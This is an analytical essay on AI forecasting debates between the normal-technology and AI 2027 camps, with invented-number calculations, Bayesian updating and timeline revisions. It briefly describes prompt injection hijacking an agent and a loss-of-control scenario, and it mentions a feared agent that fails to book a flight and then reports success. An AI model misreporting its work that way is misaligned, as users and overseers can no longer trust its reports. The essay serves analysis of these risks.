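The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, by Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi (May 2026), draws a comparison that fits neither side. It compares large language models with markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which Farrell and Shalizi call social technologies, meaning systematic ways of reorganising relations between people. A language model creates a relation between its users and the many people who wrote the text it learned from, even though users feel that they are dealing only with a machine. An earlier article, *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025), also described such models as a way for people to use information that others have accumulated.

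Markets and bureaucracies work by simplifying. A buyer sees what a product costs but not how it was made, and a census puts millions of different people into a few categories. Nobody could coordinate a modern society without such summaries, but they all leave something out, and some people lose more from this than others.

Farrell and Shalizi compare AI to grain grading in nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to raise its grade, and kept the profit. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble explaining how such a technical-looking system was rigged against them. Farrell and Shalizi expect people to have similar trouble explaining what AI does to them.

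Farrell and Shalizi question the hope that AI could replace government bureaucracies and carry out a leader's orders perfectly. Bureaucrats also balance goals that nobody can measure on one scale, such as the needs of a war and those of civilians, and Farrell and Shalizi argue that no method of optimisation can settle such choices. If China's leaders used language models to assess local officials, the officials would try to influence what the models read, much as they already manipulate economic statistics. Language models could still be very useful to a bureaucracy, for example by translating between the jargons of different armed services.

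In terms of the four attributes, Farrell and Shalizi score AI very low on independent aims. They think it is a category error to treat large models as agents in the making. Their view is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's, but they think much of what an important technology does is change institutions, rather than just being slowed down by them. In the Programmable Mutter essay, Farrell argues that new technologies spread slowly because they require deep social change, and because people fight over which changes to make and who will benefit.

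Farrell and Shalizi offer a third reading of the Industrial Revolution. Shalizi wrote in 2010 that the "Singularity", the moment when technology transforms human life beyond recognition, had already happened and was the Industrial Revolution. He and Farrell now think it is still going on, with AI as its latest stage. They put most weight on the period's new ways of organising people, such as large companies, mass markets and modern states, which made the new machines useful.

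Their comparison is also relevant to the debate about control. Markets and bureaucracies have no intentions, yet they expand, resist change and can do people serious harm that nobody intended. People could likewise lose control of AI, even if no AI wants to take it, because institutions come to depend on systems that nobody fully understands. A score for independent aims would miss this danger. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest to identifying it when they discuss risks to society as a whole, but they mostly describe people and organisations using AI for their own ends.

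The comparison is least convincing for AI that does long tasks by itself. Farrell and Shalizi concentrate on how language models summarise text, and acknowledge that this downplays other uses, such as scientific research. Unlike a market or a bureaucracy, an AI agent can be told to prove a theorem and can copy itself overnight. Farrell and Shalizi could answer that Anthropic's agents still drew on centuries of human mathematics when they proved Fermat's Last Theorem, but that doesn't show how much more such agents will soon be able to do. They decline to forecast this and want to move the debate away from whether AI will transform the human condition, but someone who has to decide this year how to regulate self-improving AI can't avoid that question.

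## Which scores change the forecast

Two people can disagree about how AI scores on bottlenecks, autonomy and generality and still make similar forecasts, because some scores affect the forecast much less than others. A small calculation helps show which scores matter, and it also shows some weaknesses of forecasting from past cases.

### A calculation with invented numbers

All the scores and numbers of years in this example are invented. They only show how scores combine into a forecast, so they are not evidence of when AI will have large effects.

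| Case (all numbers invented) | Bottlenecks | Autonomy | Generality | Years to large effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 40 |
| Computers | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 25 |
| Hiring skilled workers | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Electricity gets a middling score for generality because it had many uses, but each needed its own design. The last row represents the AI Futures Project's idea that people can bring AI into their work much as a politician consults a staffer.

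To make a forecast, we first score AI on the same three attributes. For each case, we add up the absolute differences between its scores and AI's to get a distance, d. The case then gets a weight of e^(−3d), so a case identical to AI has a weight of 1, and one at a distance of 1 has a weight of only 0.05. The forecast is the weighted average of the years:

forecast = (w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + w₃y₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

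Suppose a supporter of the normal-technology view gives AI 0.9 for bottlenecks, 0.2 for autonomy and 0.6 for generality.

| Case | Distance from AI | Weight | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.301 | 42% |
| Computers | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 | 0.407 | 57% |
| Hiring skilled workers | 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.9 | 0.003 | 0.5% |

The forecast is about 31 years, and the hiring case barely affects it. If a critic instead gives AI 0.3 for bottlenecks, 0.9 for autonomy and 0.9 for generality, the hiring case gets 97% of the weight and the forecast drops to about 3 years.

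The next table starts from the supporter's scores and replaces some of them with the critic's.

| Scores replaced | Forecast in years | Hiring's share of the weight | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 0.5% | 0.71 |
| Generality | 29 | 2% | 0.43 |
| Bottlenecks | 26 | 11% | 0.19 |
| Autonomy | 24 | 24% | 0.11 |
| Bottlenecks and generality | 20 | 31% | 0.16 |
| Autonomy and generality | 14 | 56% | 0.12 |
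| Bottlenecks and autonomy | 5 | 89% | 0.19 |
| All three | 3 | 97% | 0.42 |

Generality changes the forecast least, partly because its two invented scores are only 0.3 apart. They are close because both sides of the real debate agree that AI is already unusually general.

### Why two changes do more than their sum

Replacing the bottleneck score alone shortens the forecast by about 5 years, and replacing the autonomy score alone shortens it by about 7. Replacing both leaves a forecast of 5 years, compared with about 20 if the two effects added up.

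This happens because the effects of the two changes multiply. With the supporter's scores, electricity and computers together have about 211 times as much weight as hiring. The critic's bottleneck score alone divides that ratio by about 25, to about 8, and the critic's autonomy score alone divides it by about 67, to about 3, so either change by itself leaves electricity and computers with more weight. With both changes, hiring has about eight times as much weight as the other two cases combined.

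Large, fast effects need both high autonomy and weak bottlenecks. If an agent designs a drug without help, the drug still has to go through clinical trials, and an unrestricted chatbot saves little time if its user has to direct every step. Someone who changes their mind about only autonomy or only bottlenecks therefore has little reason to change their forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in their 2025 guide that if their view turns out to be wrong, it will probably be wrong "wholesale" rather than slightly, because each side's beliefs form a coherent whole. The calculation gives a similar result for a different reason. A forecast can stay near 25 years when someone changes their mind about either bottlenecks or autonomy, then fall to 5 years when they change their mind about the other too.

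The size of the jump depends on the number 3 in the weight, which is as arbitrary as the scores. Nobody has measured how quickly a past case should lose influence as it becomes less like AI. Changing the 3 to 1 lets distant cases keep more influence, which makes the supporter's forecast 29 years and the critic's 11. The scores still interact, but much less. Replacing both bottlenecks and autonomy takes 14 years off the forecast, while the separate effects of replacing each one add up to 11.

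### Which cases belong in the table

If we remove the hiring case, the critic's forecast rises from about 3 years to about 28, while the supporter's stays at 31. They disagree about all three of AI's scores, but their forecasts would be almost the same if they both compared AI only with electricity and computers, because no score can produce a fast forecast from slow cases alone.

The choice of cases is therefore itself a crux, and it is easy to overlook because people often make it before the argument starts. *On different worldviews*, a blog post whose author leans towards the normal-technology view, describes that view as something like a null hypothesis, meaning a default that people keep until evidence rules it out. That default is reasonable for a new technology, but someone who thinks AI is becoming a new kind of worker would start from a different one, and evidence about electricity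 wouldn't show which is right.

Giving the hiring case less weight doesn't restore the slow forecast either. If the critic agrees to give it only a tenth of its usual weight, the forecast rises to about 8 years, which is still much closer to 3 than to 28. Someone who accepts the critic's scores has to reject the comparison with workers almost entirely to get a slow forecast.

The comparison with hiring is questionable because its two years are how long a firm might take to benefit fully from new staff, while the 40 years for electricity are for a whole economy. If we replace the 2 with 10, as we might for a large wave of immigration, the critic's forecast becomes about 11 years. With the critic's scores, the forecast stays close to whatever number we enter for hiring.

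A better test is whether AI shares the abilities that can make new employees useful quickly, such as asking questions, learning from corrections and picking up how the firm works. When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, though the models got no corrections. The comparison with hiring is therefore weak for the models of 2026, but it would be much stronger if models learned from feedback as well as new employees do.

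### Scores that match no past case

The total weight in the table shows how closely AI resembles the cases overall. It is 0.71 with the supporter's scores and 0.42 with the critic's, because each set of scores lies close to at least one case. With the supporter's scores for everything except autonomy, the total is only 0.11, and the nearest case is a distance of 1 away.

The 24-year forecast for that combination looks as precise as one based on close matches, because dividing by the total weight hides how poor the matches are. It is a weighted average of three cases that took 2, 25 and 40 years, and does not describe a likely course of events. A forecaster would do better to say that AI could follow any of the three.

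Such forecasts are also unstable. Raising autonomy from 0.2 to 0.3 in the supporter's scores lowers the forecast by about a tenth of a year, but raising it from 0.9 to 1 in the mixed scores lowers the forecast by almost four years.

This matters in practice because AI in late 2026 arguably has mixed scores. The best agents can finish some tasks that take a person a working week, yet generative AI saves the average American worker less than an hour a week. Nothing in the table combines so much autonomy with such slow uptake. Past technologies may have been a better guide to AI in 2023, when it had little autonomy, than they are now. If bottlenecks weaken, using AI may become more like hiring workers, but until then evidence about AI itself is more reliable than any analogy.

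### Self-improvement and outside limits

The example leaves out self-improvement, which the AI Futures Project calls its key point of disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. We could add it as another column and give all three cases a 0, since none of them sped up its own development in the way that matters here. If AI scores s, every distance grows by s and every weight shrinks by the same factor, e^(−3s). That factor cancels out of the weighted average:

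Σ e^(−3(d + s))·y / Σ e^(−3(d + s)) = Σ e^(−3d)·y / Σ e^(−3d)

So the forecast stays the same whatever score AI gets on the attribute that one side considers most important, because no past case shows what that attribute does. The total weight, however, falls to a twentieth of what it was if s is 1, a sign that all the cases have become poor guides.

Self-improvement can therefore affect the forecast only through the other scores. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, describes one way this could happen in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He expects many weaknesses of current AI, such as needing too much data, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI companies have fully automated their research. In the example, that would raise AI's scores for generality and autonomy. The AI Futures Project also expects very capable AI to help its owners overcome bottlenecks,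 which would lower AI's score for bottlenecks.

Narayanan and Kapoor say the crux is whether the main limits lie outside the AI system. In their guide, they argue that many of these limits are, and "should be", external.

The invented scores show how the two cruxes are related. Suppose both sides agreed that self-improvement would raise AI's autonomy and generality to 0.9. The forecast would be 14 years if bottlenecks stayed at 0.9, but 3 years if self-improvement also lowered them to 0.3. The two sides would then disagree only about whether a better AI system can weaken the limits outside it.

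Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reason to give self-improvement less weight than the 14-year result suggests, even though it cuts their forecast by more than half with the bottlenecks still in place. The calculation treats bottlenecks as one of three features, so high scores on the other two can partly make up for them. But a real bottleneck limits the whole process, so on their account the forecast would stay close to 31 years even if AI reached 0.9 for autonomy and generality.

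Better scores can't resolve this disagreement, because it is about how the attributes combine. The critics can reply that some bottlenecks limit progress only until somebody finds a way around them. A clinical trial takes time because the body takes time to respond to treatment, but an approval meeting may take time only because the people involved are busy. Evidence about particular bottlenecks would therefore help more than another general comparison.

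The words "should be" also matter because only some outside limits are physical. People chose the others and can remove them. If a government stopped requiring a human to approve certain decisions, it would lower AI's bottleneck score without any technical progress. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast therefore depends on politics as well as on the technology.

### Whether the stated cruxes behave like cruxes

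Evidence about AI self-improvement has changed the AI 2027 forecasters' predictions. Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's findings that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even under their most aggressive model, the chance of a speedup that large by November 2026 had been less than 4%. They then brought their forecasts forward sharply and named METR's report as the biggest single reason.

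In their models, the loop also seems to matter less for the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher than its place in the debate implies. If progress continued at its recent pace, with no further acceleration from automation, a simple extrapolation puts that arrival in July or September 2027, depending on how they handle uncertainty. Their full model, which includes further automation, gives a median of February 2027 when they fit it to the 1.7 figure. Part of that gap arises because the full model usually starts with AI that is already better at judging which research to pursue, so further self-improvement brings the date forward by roughly half a year at most. It matters far more for what happens afterwards. Someone could therefore reject the idea of an intelligence explosion and still expect superhuman AI researchers by the end of 2027.

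In *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith observes that almost every discussion of AI safety in San Francisco concerns whether an intelligence explosion from AI self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent it. He doubts that this is the right discussion to have. The invented example gives his doubt some support, since the critic's 3-year forecast includes no self-improvement. Highly autonomous and general AI that faced weak bottlenecks could have large effects soon even if people had done all the research behind it, though an intelligence explosion would make such AI more likely to arrive soon.

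It is harder to test what would change Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, because they give no dates or probabilities that could move. In 2025 they wrote that they kept noticing more unsolved research problems in the way of recursive self-improvement, and that AI researchers were nowhere close to it. METR's findings are some evidence against that judgement, though a company whose researchers still make the important decisions hasn't achieved a self-sustaining loop. If their main forecast doesn't depend on self-improvement, they could be wrong about this without damaging the forecast, but then they can't also use the absence of self-improvement as strong evidence for it.

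### What both sides accept about strong AGI

In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, members of both camps agreed that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that it will not be one if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within about a decade.

The first claim rests on bottlenecks and on people's ability to move to other tasks. When AI takes over part of AI research, for example, something else holds the research back, so progress speeds up but not dramatically.

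The second claim follows from the definition of strong AGI, because such AI would also be better than people at taking up new tasks. In the invented example, AI would now belong next to hired workers rather than next to computers.

If both claims hold, we can express most of the disagreement as a single number, q, the probability that somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within the decade. The probability that AI stays normal for that long is then 1 − q. The AI 2027 forecasters thought q was more than a half when they signed the statement. Narayanan and Kapoor call slow change the median outcome, which implies that q is less than a half.

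This makes the two sides look closer than they are, because they don't mean quite the same thing by the arrival of strong AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor see strong AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, so its arrival within a decade would mean that the limits outside the system had turned out to be weak. They agree that their view would then have failed, but that is almost true by definition. AI 2027 makes a riskier claim, that a company could build the system first and that its capabilities would then overcome those limits.

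Under the statement, the two sides can also disagree about a slower transition. Narayanan and Kapoor think their framework might remain useful if strong AGI developed gradually. The AI 2027 forecasters think the normal period could end early if AI spent a long time matching top humans at most jobs but not at nearly all of them.

By late 2026 AI no longer fitted the agreed description of the normal period very well, although nobody had built strong AGI. Asterisk's statement describes AI before strong AGI as mostly a tool that can't operate autonomously for long, but Anthropic's agents worked for 11 days on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. METR also estimated that the pace of the company's progress had roughly doubled. A defender of the description can answer that a person still chose the theorem and that doubling the pace isn't "dramatic", a word the statement uses but doesn't define. Still,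 the evidence suggests that the transition between the two periods will be long and blurred, with AI abnormal inside a few companies while it remains normal almost everywhere else.

### Whether a middle position can be coherent

Narayanan and Kapoor warn against mixing the two views, and they are right about some mixtures. For example, both camps agree that two beliefs conflict: that AI will be better than top humans at learning any new job by 2030, and that people who lose their jobs will find new ones as they always have. If the first is true, AI could take the new jobs too.

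The warning doesn't apply to someone who is unsure which view is right. The forecasts of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, are a useful test of this. In November 2026 Patel reported that Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produced AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil himself said 10–20% over the next three years. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040.

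Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree mainly about whether a "software-only singularity" is likely. In this scenario, AI researchers keep finding much better ways to use a fixed stock of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of real data. Each improvement helps them find the next, and this continues long enough to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil doesn't rule this out, but thinks the evidence is too weak to consider it likely.

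We can check whether these estimates fit together. Assume that an explosion before 2029 would lead to full automation by 2040. For 2040 to be the median, there must be a 50% chance of full automation by then. If x is the chance of reaching it by 2040 without an early explosion, then

0.2 + 0.8x = 0.5, so x = 0.375

With a 10% chance of an explosion, x is about 0.44. Either way, the numbers are consistent. Erdil must think that, without an early explosion, full automation is more likely to come after 2040 than before. Someone who quotes only the median would miss both this and the substantial chance of a much earlier date.

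Erdil's view is more than a compromise between the two camps, because even Erdil's slower path leads to AI that outperforms people at many jobs where Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to stay ahead for at least another 50 years. AI could get there without a runaway loop if companies kept adding computing power and data. For 2027, Erdil predicts AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online game store, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In the terms of the example, Erdil expects high generality and doubts only that software research can quickly supply the rest by itself.

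Erdil's forecast has also changed a lot. An earlier interview with him and Tamay Besiroglu on Patel's podcast began with a section headed "AGI will take another 3 decades". We can't measure the change exactly, because "AGI" and "full automation" may not mean the same thing. His case still shows that someone can move towards the critics' dates without accepting their mechanism.

Lambert and Patel combine the views in opposite ways. Lambert (2026) argues in *Lossy self-improvement* that self-improvement is real but won't lead to a fast takeoff. In March 2026 Lambert expected a year or more of rapid progress at the leading companies, helped by AI that had become very good at coding. These claims are consistent if each gain makes the next one easier, but not by enough to sustain the loop. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models were less productive because they learned poorly, and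 still considers it naive to think that GPT-6 could automate all office work. Patel nevertheless expects superintelligence by 2030, because AI research might fix the problem before most firms have reorganised around today's models. Critics may doubt that it will, but Patel can consistently score AI low now and high in four years.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan now chart views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society and one for how seriously they take the bottlenecks. They put themselves in the corner where people take both seriously. They put many AI company leaders, and some of the industry's strongest critics, in the corner where people expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. In the opposite corner are people who treat existing institutions as fixed and would, for example, resist self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers.

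The view that AI is transformative but faces strong bottlenecks has a precedent in electricity if "transformative" means transforming society. Electricity did that despite strong bottlenecks, and its history supports a slow forecast. But if "transformative" means able to do a researcher's job without direction, no past technology qualifies, and the history of electricity is no guide to how long AI's bottlenecks will last.

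People with middling forecasts can still disagree about what to do. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that 20% and 50% are not hugely different in this context, and that society needs a workable plan in either case. But Erdil thought it was too early to pause AI development, while Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, called a pause or a substantial slowdown urgent. People can agree that a 20% chance of something so disruptive deserves serious preparation and still disagree about whether it justifies the downsides of stopping.

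## What evidence would move each side

Erdil and Kokotajlo will come closer to agreeing only if something happens that one of them expected more than the other did. Most AI news doesn't bring them closer, because both camps expected it.

### When an observation counts

Bayes' theorem gives the rule. Suppose for simplicity that either the transformative view (T) or the normal-technology view (N) is right. After an observation E,

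odds of T afterwards = odds of T before × P(E if T) / P(E if N)

Someone who gives T a 25% chance starts with odds of 1 to 3. If a result is twice as likely under T as under N, the odds become 2 to 3, which is a 40% chance. If the result is equally likely under both, the person should stay at 25%, however impressive it is. Three independent results that are each twice as likely under T would raise the 25% to 73%. But three record scores by the same new model aren't independent, so together they should raise the estimate little more than one of them would.

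Most benchmark records are about equally likely under both views, so they give little reason to prefer either. In their joint statement, Kapoor and colleagues agreed that by 2027 or 2028 AI could beat the best humans on every capability benchmark mentioned in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. The AI 2027 forecasters think high scores on a few of these tests, such as RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, show that the automation of AI research is near. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the same scores but don't draw that conclusion, so the scores can't settle which of them is right.

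User counts have the same weakness, since both camps know that a company can put a chatbot in front of hundreds of millions of people almost at once. Revenue is somewhat better evidence because people seldom keep paying for a tool they don't use. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcaster Wiblin put Anthropic's revenue in May 2026 at a rate of $47 billion a year. He also noted that the cost of renting an AI chip from 2022 had risen by half since December, although far better chips were available. This evidence fits the transformative view a little better than the normal-technology view, but factory owners also paid for electric motors long before they gained much from them.

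The release of GPT-5 in August 2025 disappointed many people, and interest in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay surged, which shows how easily people update on very little evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor found the surge strange because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance quickly. They are right about their own forecast, but a reader choosing between two views also has to consider what the other one predicted. A real stall in capabilities would be less likely under T than under N, so it should move the reader towards N even if N didn't predict it. By the same logic, continued rapid progress has to count for T, at least slightly. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go too far when they say that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view.

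Wiblin points out, however, that GPT-5 was exactly on the existing trend rather than a stall. Opinion then swung the other way just as fast. The programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents as "slop" in October 2025, and two months later compared them to a powerful alien tool. Epoch AI's combined index had been rising at roughly the same pace since September 2024, so anyone following it had little reason to change their mind so sharply in either direction.

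### What Narayanan named in advance

Narayanan and Kapoor have said that strong AGI within a decade or AI that achieves self-improvement would count heavily against their view. Neither would be much use as an early warning, because there would be little left to forecast by the time people could agree that it had happened.

In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (April 2025), Narayanan gave some earlier signs as he and Cotra discussed what would distinguish their views. Cotra asked about a fairly general personal assistant that worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that Narayanan would want to use it. Narayanan said this would be "a big shift". It would mean developers had overcome about half a dozen barriers in a year or two, including unreliability, cost and prompt injection, in which hidden text on a web page or in an email hijacks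 the agent.

That deadline is now weeks away. GPT-6 Astra can fill in forms and organise a calendar, but it fails more than a quarter of the tasks on a standard computer-use test. The technology writer Siegler describes a rush of new assistants, including one from SpaceXAI that was still in beta and mainly did work tasks. He also mentions two startups that investors valued at over a billion dollars almost immediately. None of these products is yet the assistant Cotra described. If such an assistant appears in the spring of 2027, though, it would be unreasonable to count the missed deadline as a success for N.

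Cotra also asked about an agent that was reliable enough to shop or plan a wedding but too slow and expensive to sell. Narayanan would find such an agent "super convincing", since costs tend to fall, but he had seen no sign that more computing power alone could make agents reliable. Some evidence from METR supports that doubt. According to Wiblin, METR's rule of thumb is that when models succeed half the time on tasks of a given length, they always complete about a third of those tasks, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. Unlimited attempts with perfect checking would therefore raise the success rate only from about 50% to 67%.

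Narayanan would also be impressed if a company developed a real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, almost entirely in the laboratory. That would be direct evidence against the claim that AI has to learn such work inside real organisations. GPT-6 Astra's ability to apply its skill at one strategy game to the sequel is a small step in this direction, but it only shows transfer between games, not to real-world work.

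In the most useful exchange, Cotra imagined being able to see everything inside AI companies and finding that staff were rapidly handing decisions to AI in many areas, including purchasing and moving large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be really strong evidence and would substantially change many of the views they had discussed. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic are the closest anyone has come to seeing inside a company in this way. Benchmark progress there had roughly doubled in pace while people still made the important decisions. This counts against treating the handover of decisions to AI as the warning sign for fast progress, because progress sped up before any such handover.

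Narayanan dislikes narrow yes-or-no questions and would rather judge a whole worldview against a collection of indicators. This avoids tests that a technicality can decide, but it also lets each side interpret the results in its own favour. Narayanan and Kapoor's plan for HAL, their leaderboard for AI agents, would leave less room for that. They want HAL to show when agents have become capable enough to transform a particular field. If agents reach that level of capability and the field changes only slowly, the normal-technology view gains support. If the field changes within a year or two, the external barriers to change were weaker than Narayanan and Kapoor think.

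### What moves the AI 2027 forecasters

The AI 2027 forecasters have said more about what would change their dates than about what would make them give up their mechanism. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in a footnote to *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) that if nobody at the AI companies expected to automate coding by 2029, that would be a good reason to think it won't happen by then. Kokotajlo also gives a 10–20% chance of a long plateau in AI progress, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of a podcast interview.

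Their forecasting model gives a more exact answer. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, described a simple way to predict an "automated coder", meaning AI so good that the leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. The method starts with uplift, u, which is how many times faster programmers at AI companies work with AI than without it. It assumes that u − 1 doubles every D months until uplift reaches a level U at which the company no longer needs the people. The wait in months is then

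D × log₂((U − 1) / (u − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a final uplift of 20. These give 5 × log₂ 19, or about 21 months, which puts the automated coder in May 2028. Changing one estimate at a time shows which measurements affect that date most.

| Estimate changed | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Uplift is already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported on average | Autumn 2027 |
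| Uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study | Spring 2029 |
| Uplift doubles every 10 months instead of 5 | Early 2030 |

The staff survey probably overstates uplift, and METR thinks its study understates it because programmers who found AI most useful were less willing to take part. But even this large gap between estimates of today's uplift changes the predicted date less than halving uplift's growth rate would. So the best evidence against an early date would be slow growth in uplift across controlled trials repeated every few months with the same kinds of programmer.

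A study of this kind has already led Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their forecast dates later, though it was only part of the reason. In 2025 METR found that experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI even though they believed it was speeding them up. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the two forecasters' earlier medians for AGI, including the following.

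| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |

In April 2026 they moved their dates about a year and a half earlier again, mainly because they now thought METR's time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also revised a judgement. He had assumed that an automated coder would need to succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person three years, and he cut this to one year after a single model, Opus 4.6, impressed him.

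Lifland's median forecast moved earlier in every revision between 2021 and April 2025. Forecasters who fully use their evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision, so this run suggests that Lifland was updating too slowly, though it could also be luck. The later revisions went in both directions, which looks more consistent with full use of the evidence.

Nearly all the reasons the forecasters give concern what AI can do or how much it helps programmers. They rarely cite evidence from hospitals, courts or ordinary firms, which is the evidence Narayanan and Kapoor give most weight. Both sides could therefore follow the same year's news fairly and still not move closer to agreement.

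### How the scenario compares with events

The AI 2027 forecasters have also graded their own scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, calculated that by the start of 2026, progress on the scenario's numerical measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Other ways of averaging the same predictions gave 75% or 84%. By August the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70–90%. It turned this into a date by stretching the scenario's calendar. The scenario starts in April 2025 (2025.25) and automates coding at the beginning of 2027, so at 75% of the pace the date becomes

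2025.25 + (2027 − 2025.25) / 0.75 ≈ 2027.6

or about August 2027.

This assumes that events will follow the scenario in the same order, just more slowly. But the part of the scenario whose dates have passed mostly describes better coding agents and heavier investment, which a supporter of N can also accept. So being nearly on schedule in 2026 is only weak evidence for T. The scenario diverges from N in 2027, when AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in about a year, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety research.

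The scenario's predictions have been least accurate about how people respond to AI. Its authors say their biggest numerical error was on public attention to AI, although they suspect they chose a poor measure. They also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but have seen no sign of this. Their prediction that China's best models would trail by six months was close, as the gap turned out to be about seven.

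Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, written in 2021 about the years to 2026, has a similar record. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" and say Kokotajlo has conceded that his predictions about society went in the wrong direction. Two scenarios aren't many, but they support Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that technical progress is easier to predict than its social effects. That is a reason to give more weight to AI 2027's forecast of when AI will automate research than to its forecast of what will happen next.

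### The joint predictions in December 2026

The joint statement of November 2025 contains several dated predictions that both camps accepted.

| Prediction | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI could beat the best humans on the main benchmarks of 2025 | 2027 or 2028 | Looks likely |
| AI might still be unable to book a flight reliably | End of 2029 | Open |
| AI will not be able to discover new science independently | Early 2029 | Already doubtful in mathematics |
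| Strong AGI will probably not have arrived | Before 2029 | The AI 2027 forecasters have moved away from it |

In the statement, the benchmark result is only "possible", and nobody would be very surprised by the failure to book flights. A prediction worded this way is almost impossible to get wrong. AI has already almost completed FrontierMath's hardest tier, so at least the difficult mathematics tests seem unlikely to remain unsolved until 2028.

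The two sides' disagreement about booking flights is clearer in a footnote than in the prediction. Both worry about an AI agent that gets lost on an airline's website, fails to book anything and then reports success. The AI 2027 forecasters think developers will plausibly fix such flaws within five years and probably within ten, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Unreliable booking in 2029 would therefore hardly favor either side, but if by 2030 an AI agent made serious errors no more often than a human travel agent, that would be real evidence for the transformative view.

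The prediction about science was the first to face contrary evidence. An OpenAI model disproved a central conjecture in geometry in the first half of 2026, months before AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If mathematics counts as science, both camps were too cautious. They can still argue that AI did not do this work "independently", since people chose the problems, and the agents in the CRUX study did badly when they had to decide for themselves what to try next. The result still favours T somewhat, because the AI 2027 forecasters "only barely" accepted this slow picture of the years to 2029 and so must have thought an early breakthrough more likely than Narayanan and Kapoor did.

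### The revision of November 2026

In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder was November 2027, Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030. They said their timelines hadn't changed much and they felt somewhat more confident, partly because three methods had given similar dates. Less than three months later, they and their co-authors all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. The agreement between the three methods was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the same people had guessed the inputs to each.

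METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main cause. Lifland and colleagues took a factor of 1.7 from it, which is roughly METR's doubled pace divided by the 1.2-times pace that would remain without AI's share of the acceleration. They estimate that AI's contribution is five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario.

The 1.7 figure is less certain than the revision makes it look. METR's plausible range for the pace is 1.3 to 3, and the same arithmetic then puts AI's contribution between 1.2 and 2.1. Using the pace of 1.4 for all developers' models, the contribution is 1.3.

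The forecasters' method also deserves some caution. They kept their August model but discarded nearly all of its simulated futures because those didn't match the new figure. A model that made the actual result so unlikely may have errors that make the remaining futures unreliable too. The forecasters looked for such errors and reached no firm conclusion. When they also required the speed-up to have been 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted dates became later. Simpler methods also gave later dates. For example, extending the trend in how much faster staff say they work with AI gives mid-2028.

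Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the revision but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also asks what people had expected METR to find, given what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their progress. The complaint is fair, because people who trusted the companies' statements should have revised their forecasts months earlier. Those who suspected the companies of exaggerating did learn something from an outside evaluator, though Anthropic's redactions limited how much they could learn.

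One clear benefit of the revision is that the camps now disagree about the near future, which they hardly did when they wrote the joint statement. In 2025, the AI 2027 team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look much the same. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

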